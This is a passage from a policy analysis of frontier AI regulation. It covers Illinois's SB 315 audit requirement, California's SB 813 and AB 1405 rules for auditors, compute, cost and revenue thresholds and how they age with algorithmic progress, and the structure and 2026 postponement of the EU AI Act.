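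The audit adds substantially to what California and New York law already require. Latham & Watkins expects companies that comply in those states to need no significant new spending for more than a year, because the rest of the act requires little they aren't already doing. SB 1047 also had a yearly audit, but SB 315 is lighter because it has no ban on risky releases for an auditor to check, so a company that faithfully follows a weak framework should pass.

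### California's SB 813 and AB 1405

California's two laws of September 2026 regulate the auditors. SB 813, whose final text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organization" (IVO). An IVO must show that it can assess the risks of an AI system and choose sound methods for doing so. The agency must set rules for suspending an IVO that misleads it, lacks independence or fails to keep information secure. The act explicitly does not require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or run an AI system.

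CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that earlier versions of the bill went much further. The 2025 version would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model then injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. That would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, and a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. By January 2026 the bill had replaced this with a new state commission, and a later version directed the commission to write standards for assessing AI systems. The final text has neither the commission nor the presumption, and lets a court treat an audit as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim.

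From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from offering, selling or carrying out a "covered AI audit" without registering with the same agency. An earlier definition covered only audits required by state statute. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) covers any audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. SB 53 requires no audit, so the earlier definition would have excluded an audit that a developer voluntarily paid for to check its compliance.

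A registered auditor may not assess its own work or assign anyone to an audit who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months. The auditor must report what it did not examine and where evidence or access was missing, which should make it harder for a company to present a three-week test as proof of safety. Legislators dropped a useful safeguard from an earlier version, a rule barring auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final text only forbids them from seeking or accepting one during the audit.

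Both laws are light touch for developers by any of the four baselines because these duties fall on auditors. The timing is awkward for Illinois because its first audits will begin a year before California's register opens.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

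The accord and Illinois's SB 315 both involve an outside auditor, but a company can face a civil penalty for ignoring SB 315 and only embarrassment for ignoring the accord. SB 315 also sets the minimum contents of the audit report and requires the company to publish a version of it. The accord could not easily replace SB 315. The law lets a developer comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead if the state agency finds its standards substantially equivalent, but a voluntary pledge doesn't fit those categories well.

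If a company promised in the framework it publishes under SB 53 to use the accord's auditor, California could still enforce that promise until the company changed the framework.

### Cost, independence, expertise and standards

Cost is the weakest objection to the Illinois law. A $1 million audit would be 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered. Even a $5 million audit at AAL-3 would be 1%, and much less for the biggest developers. Andreessen Horowitz argued in 2024 that audits would fall hardest on startups, but Illinois exempts any developer with revenue of $500 million or less. The audit will also take time from the staff who know the safety work best, which the fee does not include. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, no more than the likely price of a serious audit, so fines alone may not persuade a reluctant company to pay for a good one. The $3 million cap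 on later violations helps somewhat.

The harder problem is that the company picks and pays its auditor. Keith reported that Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator preparing a new frontier bill, said in December that his colleagues were weighing mandatory audits and how to prevent this conflict of interest. Illinois bars a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars payment that depends on the result. SB 813 has a similar rule on payment for IVOs. Even with these rules, an auditor still has an incentive to get hired again the next year.

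Brundage and colleagues suggest mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a friendly auditor, and cooling-off periods for people moving between auditors and the companies they audit. At AAL-3, they would have someone other than the audited company pay. They also propose a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of US listed companies. Illinois relies more on publicity. A named auditor has to sign a report that competitors and journalists can read, at least in redacted form. This is a real safeguard, but it works better against obvious sloppiness than against a generous reading of the evidence.

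Few people are qualified to do the work. Latham & Watkins warns that financial auditors may not understand frontier models, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. A company that grows past the revenue threshold after 2028 will have 90 days to find an auditor. But the law covers so few companies that a handful of good teams could serve all of them at first, and the 2028 start date gives audit firms time to hire. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors share the work, with one firm leading and specialists in security or biology joining it. However, with so few customers, an auditor could end up depending on one or two companies for most of its income, which would make it harder to stay independent.

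California's AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence and competence rules if they follow their own profession's standards. This will quickly enlarge the pool of auditors, but it may prove unwise. Although those standards require accountants to be competent for the work they accept, they were not written with frontier models in mind.

Opponents in Illinois focused on the lack of standards. According to Capitol Wolf's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, Republican Senator John Curran complained in committee that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Senators then added rules on who could conduct an audit and what it had to contain. Ninia Linero of the trade group TechNet still objected, telling the committee on 20 May that private auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations" without national standards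 or certification. At the December panel, Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association also wanted lawmakers to define what an audit measures, and suggested using bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization.

Illinois auditors can measure a company against the act and the company's own framework. But Linero is right about vague frameworks, because the auditor must either decide what they require or accept whatever the company did. Audits could also add to companies' existing incentive to write vague frameworks. Regulators could counter this by setting a minimum standard, but having auditors enforce it would make the law much stricter than the trade groups want. The complaint about missing standards is therefore partly an argument for stricter regulation.

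An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a version of SB 813 in which a state agency would have published an "advanced safety standard" for systems that substantially exceeded the minimum requirements. The final act leaves standards to a report to the legislature and to working groups that must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

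Even with good standards, these audits would cover a limited range of harms. Brundage and colleagues judge that SB 53 and the RAISE Act deal fully with information security, only partly with deliberate misuse and unintended behaviour by AI systems, and not at all with social harms such as addiction. Audits in Illinois have roughly the same limits, so a favourable report does not show whether a chatbot is safe for teenagers.

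### Who backed the laws, and in what words

The Illinois law, SB 315, won unusually broad support with a yearly audit still in the text. The Senate passed it by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), which lists 11 Republicans among its sponsors. Senator Curran became a co-sponsor the week after the Senate vote. Anthropic, Senate Republicans and a policy group called Secure AI had asked for some of the May amendments, which also moved a key deadline from 2027 to 2028. If "common sense" means agreement on duties as well as goals, SB 315 has a stronger claim to the label than either SB 1047 or SB 53.

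Much of the language about the Illinois law emphasized its strength. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) quoted a description of the state as a "national leader in setting guardrails for responsible innovation and growth". Governor JB Pritzker's office called the law the strongest AI accountability framework in the country, MeriTalk SLG reported. Illinois Senate Democrats called it Senator Mary Edly-Allen's landmark law in *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. Republicans were more restrained. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) stressed that the act followed similar laws in California and New York.

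SB 813 passed its last Senate vote by 37 to 0, after losing nearly every provision that could have burdened a developer. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists the bill's source as Fathom, an organisation that also employs a co-author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. The Business Software Alliance (2025), which represents software companies, opposed AB 1405, while BABL AI, an audit firm with an interest in the outcome, testified in favour.

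McNerney's press release comes closest to the old "light touch" label, though it doesn't use those words. It accurately calls SB 813 a "voluntary flexible framework", but it also calls it a "landmark law", which is an overstatement because the act requires nothing of developers. It quotes McNerney on the "real threats to humanity" from powerful AI systems working with agents. The Hugging Face break-in may have made a light touch less attractive to promote by then, but it can't explain the tone in Illinois, where Pritzker signed SB 315 ten days before Hugging Face announced the attack.

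## Who is covered: compute, cost, revenue and capability

Illinois's audit requirements and California's publication rules apply only to companies above certain thresholds. Many companies build or adapt AI models, but most pose little catastrophic risk and would struggle to pay for a frontier developer's compliance work. Without a threshold, a law would either burden them all or leave officials to identify the dangerous ones case by case.

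In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Newsom's working group described a threshold as a simple rule that gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds a fixed value of a measured quantity. The Federal Reserve, for example, supervises banks more closely once they hold $250 billion in assets. Such rules are crude because risk rises gradually. Under SB 53, a developer has no duties until it passes 10^26 operations, when it takes on several.

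The working group set out three practical tests for a threshold:

- **Determination time:** how early a developer can know that it is above the threshold. A duty to secure a model during training does little good if nobody knows until release that the duty applies.
- **Measurability:** whether people agree on how to measure the quantity.
- **External verifiability:** whether anyone but the company can check the answer. The group pointed to an earlier AI rule in New York, where companies decided for themselves whether they were in scope and the result was widespread "null compliance".

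It also advised lawmakers to start from a law's purpose. A law meant to spare startups could use headcount or revenue, while one meant to stop misuse of dangerous capabilities could use test results. The enacted text of SB 53, which AGORA reproduces, directs the Department of Technology to consider close versions of all three tests when it reviews the act's definitions each year.

### Training compute

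Training compute is a proxy for what a model can do, which is itself a proxy for how much harm it could cause. Compute became the standard measure because of "scaling laws", the finding that models improve fairly predictably as developers train them with more compute and data. Regulators could therefore roughly predict a model's abilities from the resources used to train it (Caputo 2025).

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, made the practical case for compute thresholds. Regulating dangerous capabilities would be more direct, but developers often learn what a model can do only after training or even releasing it, and by then someone may have stolen it. A compute threshold applies before training starts and affects only a few companies, each of which trains a frontier model once or twice a year. Belfield acknowledged that the case would be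 much weaker if scaling laws failed or algorithms improved a great deal.

Compute is harder to measure than it looks. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) listed questions that a legal definition has to answer. Training runs often crash and restart from a saved point, so a definition has to say whether the lost work counts. It also has to say whether to count the compute a developer uses to generate artificial training data.

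Suppose a developer used 8 × 10^25 operations for its final training run, 1.5 × 10^25 for crashed attempts, and 1 × 10^25 to generate artificial data. The total is 1.05 × 10^26, just above the 10^26 threshold, but the final run alone is below it. SB 53 does not mention crashed attempts or artificial data. If two states with the same threshold counted this compute differently, a model could be a frontier model in one state and not in the other.

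*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes a broad count that includes data preparation, repeated work and abandoned branches of training, but allows reasonable estimates. It argues that counting only the final run would let developers keep much of their work hidden from regulators. The drawback is more bookkeeping for companies near the threshold.

Compute is also hard to verify. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the UK and the 2023 US executive order all relied on companies' self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of checking them. A cloud provider could check a customer's figures, but a company that trains in its own data centre has no outside provider to do so.

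#### Distillation, fine-tuning and computation at the time of use

Even a perfect count of training compute would miss some capable models. In distillation, a developer trains a small student model on the outputs of a large teacher model, which gives the student much of the teacher's ability for far less compute. If the teacher took 3 × 10^26 operations and the student 5 × 10^24, the student is at one-twentieth of the 10^26 threshold unless the law also counts the teacher's compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* recommends counting it and notes that the European Commission does. SB 53 counts the compute a developer uses to change "a preceding foundation model", which doesn't clearly cover training a new model on an old one's outputs.

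SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used", so a startup that lightly fine-tunes another company's frontier model probably doesn't become one. This exempts thousands of ordinary users of published models from the act's duties, but also someone who removes a published model's safeguards with a little extra training.

Computation at the time of use is the biggest problem for thresholds based on training compute. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 from 2024, work through a problem at length before answering, and they do better on many tasks when given longer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or makes many attempts. The EU's and SB 53's thresholds don't count this computation, and neither did the 2023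 executive order's.

Ball and Ramakrishnan gave the example of o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. They also doubted that hundreds of small models working together are safer than one large model just because each took less compute to train.

Part of their criticism doesn't apply to SB 53. They defined training compute as the compute used before reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns from rewards. They reported estimates that such later stages had grown from about 1% of the total to between 10% and 20%. SB 53, which Newsom signed two months after their paper appeared, explicitly counts the compute used for reinforcement learning. The working group advised using compute, if at all, as an easy first filter to find developers who might need closer scrutiny.

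### Training cost

SB 1047 combined a compute threshold with a training cost threshold of $100 million. Inside Global Tech described the cost threshold as a way to exclude models from small companies. Cost is a proxy for a developer's resources, and a developer can estimate it before training because the threshold counts only the cost of compute.

The final bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), required developers to estimate training costs using average cloud prices at the start of training, so a company with cheap chips of its own couldn't avoid coverage by reporting its actual spending. But developers made the estimate themselves, and the bill required only that it be reasonable.

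A cost threshold weakens as compute gets cheaper. If 10^26 operations cost $80 million, $100 million buys 1.25 × 10^26. If the price halves, it buys 2.5 × 10^26, so a developer can use twice as much compute to train a model without the law applying. The bill made this slightly worse by raising the dollar figure with inflation. A rising compute limit would suit a legislature that only wanted to protect startups, but not one worried about what models trained with a given amount of compute can do.

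### Revenue

Revenue is a proxy for a company's ability to pay for compliance and, more loosely, for how widely people use its products. It is a very poor measure of how dangerous a model is. But it does well on the working group's practical tests, because a company knows last year's revenue before it starts a new model, and accountants and tax authorities have long agreed on how to measure it.

The group nevertheless advised against basing coverage on general measures of company size. DeepSeek had shown that a small organisation could build an influential and potentially risky model, and even OpenAI and Anthropic had fairly few employees. A size threshold could also cover huge companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI.

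SB 53 avoids covering companies in unrelated industries by using a compute threshold as well as a revenue threshold. A supermarket chain with $50 billion in revenue has no duties unless it trains a frontier model. The problem of small developers remains, as it does under the RAISE Act with a company like Safe Superintelligence.

The act also uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A developer that earned $200 million last year and $900 million this year has the lighter duties until January, perhaps while it is releasing its most capable models. But SB 53 includes the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control, so a large technology company can't avoid the heavier duties by training its models in a small subsidiary.

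### Measured capability

A law could instead apply to any model that shows a dangerous ability in testing, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. US product safety law similarly limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, which a laboratory can check. The working group called this kind of threshold promising for safety laws because it measures almost exactly what those laws are meant to control.

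AI has no equivalent of the lead test. Experts disagree about which evaluations to trust, and the results come only after training. Outsiders could repeat a company's tests, which is an advantage over compute, but only with access to the model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argued that if finding a dangerous capability makes the law apply, a developer has a reason not to look for one. SB 53 avoids this incentive by using compute and revenue to decide who is covered, and then requiring large developers to describe the capability thresholds they use. A developer that tests for nothing is still covered and has to disclose that publicly.

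The EU uses a compute threshold by default but lets regulators consider other evidence, including test results, the size of the training data and whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert them to a risky model below the threshold. This covers more models than a compute threshold alone would, but makes it harder for developers to know in advance whether the rules will apply to them.

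### Three developers compared

The example below shows how much the choice of threshold matters. In it, each developer has trained only one model, costs are calculated at average cloud prices, and revenue is for the previous year and includes affiliates.

| | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^25 |
| Training cost | $250 million | $60 million | $100 million |
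| Annual revenue | $900 million | $80 million | $50 billion |
| SB 1047, as passed in August 2024 | Covered in full; fines of up to $25 million, then $75 million, if a violation causes harm or an imminent threat | Not covered, because the cost is too low | Not covered, because the compute is too low and the cost does not exceed $100 million |
| SB 53, as signed in September 2025 | Covered, with the heavier duties; fines of up to $1 million per violation | Covered, with the lighter duties and no fines under the act | Not covered, because the compute is too low |
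| EU AI Act's 10^25 presumption | Covered, at 30 times the threshold | Covered, at 15 times the threshold | Covered, at 6 times the threshold |

The EU presumes that all three models pose systemic risk, which subjects them to its heaviest duties for general-purpose models. The two California bills treat Developer B differently. SB 1047 was much stricter, but SB 53 applies to more developers because its lighter duties have no cost or revenue threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called SB 53 "much narrower", which was true of its heavier duties but not of the number of developers it covers.

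Whether SB 1047 covers Developer B also depends on an estimate. Developer B pays $40 million for every 10^26 operations, while Developer A pays about $83 million. At Developer A's price, Developer B's training run would cost $125 million and the bill would cover it. SB 53 requires no such calculation, but if a company with as much revenue as Developer C bought Developer B, the heavier duties would apply to Developer B.

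Developer C is by far the richest of the three, and neither California bill covers it. Under SB 53, adding just over 4 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning to its model would take it from no duties to the heaviest ones. A company that wanted to avoid the law could stop just below that amount.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed that laws cover companies based on how much they spend on AI, instead of covering models based on their compute. Their sample text would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current year. They offered the figure as an illustration and suggested that a law could instead count only spending on compute.

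They argued that many of the risks come from how a company behaves, which a law about individual models can miss. A company might fail to protect a powerful new training method from foreign spies, or hire an employee who sabotages its safety systems. Such a law can also miss that two models may be more dangerous together than apart, for example if one is a skilled autonomous agent and the other, though weaker, knows a lot about biological weapons.

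They compared AI with banking and medicine. Regulators approve drugs one at a time, because a drug doesn't become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they supervise banks as institutions, because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. An AI model in wide use is more like the bank's product, since its safety depends on continuous monitoring by the company that runs it.

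A spending trigger would also be easier for legislators to keep up to date, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. Nobody would have to decide whether an update counts as a new model. A company could report at regular intervals on any dangerous capabilities it had found in its systems.

There are good objections to a spending trigger. Companies could divide their spending among subsidiaries, though Ball and Ramakrishnan replied that courts and regulators already know how to look through such arrangements, and that evasion would be obvious among so few companies. The spending that counts is also hard to define. Their sample text covers research that aims at reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", and a company could dispute that wording for years. The trigger also misses a developer that reaches the frontier cheaply.

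In the example above, a $1 billion spending trigger could reverse the result under SB 53. Developer C could easily spend that much on AI each year, so the law would probably cover it. Developer A's training run cost $250 million, so it would be covered only if its total spending on AI research were more than four times that amount.

The more serious objection to Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach is that dangerous capabilities might spread to many companies behind the frontier. They conceded that it might then be inadequate, and that they had no very good answer for those companies. They still thought their approach would be necessary, because the most advanced companies would continue to pose distinctive risks.

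SB 53 largely combines the two approaches. It uses a model's compute and the company's revenue to decide who is covered, but its heavier duties extend to internal governance and security against theft. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought a law of this kind could be a sensible step towards one based on companies. SB 53 still requires a report for each new or "substantially modified" model, and lets large developers explain in their own frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial.

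### How a fixed threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations to reach today will take 10^26/g^t after t years. Over time, equally capable models will therefore fall below a fixed compute threshold.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI published a widely used estimate of g in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This gives a g of about 2.8, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

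| Years after the threshold is set | Slow progress (g = 1.8) | Central estimate (g = 2.8) | Fast progress (g = 5.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 6.7 × 10^23 |

The executive order's threshold of 10^26 operations dates from October 2023, a little over three years ago. On the central estimate, a developer now needs only about 5 × 10^24 operations to match a model that would have taken 10^26 then, which is below even the EU's threshold. If Developer C trained its model in late 2026, its 6 × 10^25 operations would be equivalent to about 3.5 × 10^26 at 2023 efficiency, even on the slow estimate. The order would have required a report on a model that capable in 2023, but SB 53 doesn't cover Developer C today.

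These figures are rough. The data end in 2023, before reasoning models, and the formula assumes that progress is steady and the same for models of every size. It also leaves out the compute used when a model runs, which can make the model more capable without more training. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, claimed in 2024 that reasoning was equivalent to a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency. He was promoting his own company's method, but even a small fraction of that gain would exceed several years of ordinary progress.

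A fixed compute threshold instead becomes too broad over time if the goal is to cover only the most advanced models. Ansari's paper on hardware cites an estimate that the compute used for frontier models doubles about every six months. At that rate, it grows 64-fold in three years, so the threshold would have to rise from 10^26 to 6.4 × 10^27 to keep pace. Otherwise, more and more ordinary models would cross it. Ball and Ramakrishnan worried that this would burden companies well behind the frontier and use up regulators' scarce expertise on models that don't need it.

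A fixed threshold can therefore miss small models that are as capable as the ones it was meant to cover, and still include large models that are no longer near the frontier.

### Are small models as dangerous?

Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 was that smaller models might be just as dangerous as the largest ones. This is clearly possible for specialised models. The Assembly committee's analysis describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers took an AI system for designing drugs and changed it to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it had produced 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents, including new molecules that might be deadlier than known ones. Someone would still have to make and deliver the chemicals to use them as weapons. Lowering SB 53's compute threshold wouldn't bring a system like this under the act, which covers only general-purpose models.

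The objection is partly right for general-purpose models, since a small model such as o1-mini can beat larger ones at particular tasks. But if two developers use the same methods, including reasoning and distillation, the one with more compute should usually get the more capable model. New dangers are therefore likely to appear first in the largest models and reach smaller ones later. The central estimate is that a model trained with a tenth of the compute catches up with today's largest in a little over two years, with a range of roughly one and a half to four years.

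How much this matters depends on whether a capability stops being dangerous once it is no longer new. A model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon will be just as harmful in three years, when many more people may have one like it. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought the best protection in such a world might be to make hospitals, power grids and other infrastructure more resilient, partly with the help of frontier models. The delay before such models spread gives governments time to do this. Requirements for the largest models could also give them early warning of which capabilities to prepare for.

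Newsom's objection was therefore a good reason to add to SB 1047, but a weak reason to veto it. Covering only the largest models leaves a gap, but the veto left the largest models uncovered too. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has the same compute threshold and much the same gap.

### Who changes the threshold

Because fixed thresholds can go out of date, SB 1047 would have required California's Government Operations Agency to update the bill's compute thresholds every year from 2027, with the approval of the new Board of Frontier Models. If the agency missed the first deadline, the existing thresholds would have remained in force. Only the legislature could have changed the cost threshold, so lowering the compute threshold would not have brought in models that cost less.

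The EU's AI Act also allows the European Commission to change the 10^25 threshold but, as Ansari notes, has no formula for doing so automatically. Ansari cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it regularly.

An early version of SB 53 gave this power to the attorney general. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025), which covers the July 2025 text, noted that this would let the law keep up with the technology but also give one official a lot of power over AI companies. Yearly advice from the Department of Technology replaced the attorney general's role, and the first is due by 1 January 2027.

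The advisory route is slow. An ordinary bill based on the first report would normally take effect in January 2028, more than two years after Newsom signed SB 53. On the central estimate, the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold in that time. Legislators could act without waiting for a report, but they would have to notice the problem themselves and then overcome the same industry opposition again.

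A regulator can change a threshold faster than a legislature can, but its decisions are easier to challenge in court. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses two limits on US federal agencies. Courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, as they did under the Chevron doctrine, and the "major questions" doctrine requires clear permission from Congress for decisions of great importance. A federal frontier AI law would therefore have to say explicitly that an agency may change the threshold. State agencies answer to state law, so these limits would not automatically have applied to SB 1047.

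Whoever can change the threshold also needs to know which way to move it. SB 1047 directed its agency to cover models that pose a significant risk of critical harm, which could mean lowering the threshold as small models improve. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to keep the definition at the frontier of AI development, which means raising the threshold as the largest models grow. SB 53 is therefore likely to cover fewer of the models that can do serious damage, even if the legislature follows every recommendation it receives.

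Legislators could avoid the delay by writing automatic annual changes to the threshold into the law, but they would have to guess the rate of progress in advance. After three years, the slow and fast estimates of g differ by a factor of about 25, so the scheduled threshold could easily end up further from the right number than an unchanged one. A regulator with a clear goal and the power to change every part of the definition, including the dollar figures, could correct its mistakes more easily.

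## Comprehensive laws: the EU, Colorado and Connecticut

Comprehensive laws cover harms that frontier AI bills leave out, such as software that unfairly rejects job applicants. The European Union has the most developed of these laws. Colorado passed the first in a US state but replaced it before it took effect. Connecticut passed a broad law in 2026 that some lawyers do not call comprehensive.

### How the EU AI Act works

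The AI Act's requirements for an AI system depend mainly on what the system is for. The Act applies to "providers", who develop a system or model and put it on the EU market, and to "deployers", the businesses and public bodies that use one. Importers and distributors also have duties, according to Cooley. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that a provider in California has the same duties as one in Berlin if it sells in the EU.

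| Part of the Act | Who has the main duties | When they apply | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Providers and deployers | Eight bans since 2 February 2025, two more from 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| High-risk uses | Mostly providers, with lighter duties for deployers | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | €15 million or 3% |
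| Transparency | Providers and deployers | Since 2 August 2026, with some extra time for older systems | €15 million or 3% |
| General-purpose models | Providers of the models | Since 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |

For most companies, the maximum EU fine for breaking the rules on general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit once turnover passes €500 million, which is about the size at which California's SB 53 starts treating a developer as large. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million in the EU, while California's cap would still be $1 million per violation.

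#### Banned practices

Hogan Lovells' *The EU AI Act Prohibited AI Practices* (2024) lists the original eight bans:

- manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques;
- exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation;
- "social scoring" that leads to unfavourable treatment;
- predictive policing;
- building facial recognition databases by scraping images;
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education;
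- using biometric data to infer personal characteristics;
- live biometric identification by police in public places.

Some have exceptions. For example, employers may infer emotions for medical or safety reasons, and police may use live identification to prevent an imminent threat. None of these practices requires a frontier model. An employer could monitor workers' faces with a webcam and a small classifier, and a law with a training threshold of 10^26 operations would not cover that system.

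About a year after the bans began, no authority had announced any action under them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The report also described enforcement power as "highly scattered" among national bodies. The bans may still have had an effect if some companies dropped banned products without waiting for a regulator.

The two newer bans cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported that the Commission opened an investigation into X in January 2026 under a separate law on online platforms, after manipulated sexual images linked to its Grok tool appeared on the site.

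The text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) treats providers and deployers differently. A provider breaks the ban if its system is meant for making such material, or if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make it. A general image generator with good filters therefore stays legal even if a determined user sometimes gets past them.

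#### High-risk uses

Suppose a software company sells a program that ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain uses it to decide whom to interview. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists employment as one of the Act's eight high-risk areas. The others include education, biometrics, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and access to essential services. Credit scoring is on the list because it determines who can get money, housing or electricity, according to the recitals reproduced by the Future of Life Institute.

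The software company, as the provider, must do most of the work. According to FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, the company will need systems for managing risk and quality, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight, adequate accuracy and a conformity assessment, which is a formal check that the program meets the rules. It must also examine its training data for bias. For most uses on the list, including hiring, the provider does the conformity assessment itself.

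The supermarket chain, as the deployer, must follow the provider's instructions, tell applicants that it is using the program, and have a competent person oversee it. Public bodies, and lenders that score people's credit, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights.

If the chain instead sets up an ordinary chatbot to rank applicants, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the heavier duties. The chatbot's maker must then supply documentation, warn of known failures and allow access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that customers should not turn its product into a high-risk system.

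This requires someone to look for bias before the program rejects anyone, a protection no frontier bill gives applicants. The weak point is that the company assesses itself, so applicants have to trust that it did so properly, as with the frameworks that developers publish under SB 53.

The second group of high-risk systems is AI that helps ensure the safety of products, such as medical devices, that already need an outside check under EU safety law.

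#### Transparency

Some duties apply to AI that is neither banned nor high-risk. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious, and must put machine-readable marks on generated content. Deployers must label deepfakes. These rules bind public authorities as well as companies, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, and providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks.

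#### General-purpose models

The rules on general-purpose models are the part of the Act closest to a frontier AI bill. Every provider must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for those above its compute threshold, must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes large-scale harm to fundamental rights, so it covers much more than the deaths and property damage that US frontier bills address.

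These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, get access to models for evaluation, order a provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). Access to models is the most important of these powers, because neither SB 53 nor Illinois's SB 315 gives a regulator the right to test a model.

A provider can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by relying on a code of practice that the EU has assessed as adequate. Companies can follow the code instead of guessing what the Act requires. Some US developers would like to use federal agreements in a similar way.

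The Commission's AI Office is responsible for this work, including evaluating frontier models, but may not have enough staff to do it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

#### Did the EU claim restraint?

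The Act's defenders claim a kind of restraint for it, though they don't call it light touch. They describe it as "risk-based", meaning that it imposes almost no duties for a spam filter and many for a hiring program. The claim is fair if breadth and stringency are considered together, since most AI systems fall outside the demanding parts, but companies that make high-risk products still face many duties.

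### The July 2026 amendment

The high-risk duties for hiring, credit and the other listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. Less than a week before that date, an amending law postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

The recitals of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) give the reasons for the delay. The technical standards for compliance were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise companies. The EU concluded that starting on time would raise costs too much. The Commission had proposed in November 2025 to tie the start date to the readiness of standards, but the Council and Parliament chose fixed dates, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but the duties will now begin whether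 or not the standards are ready.

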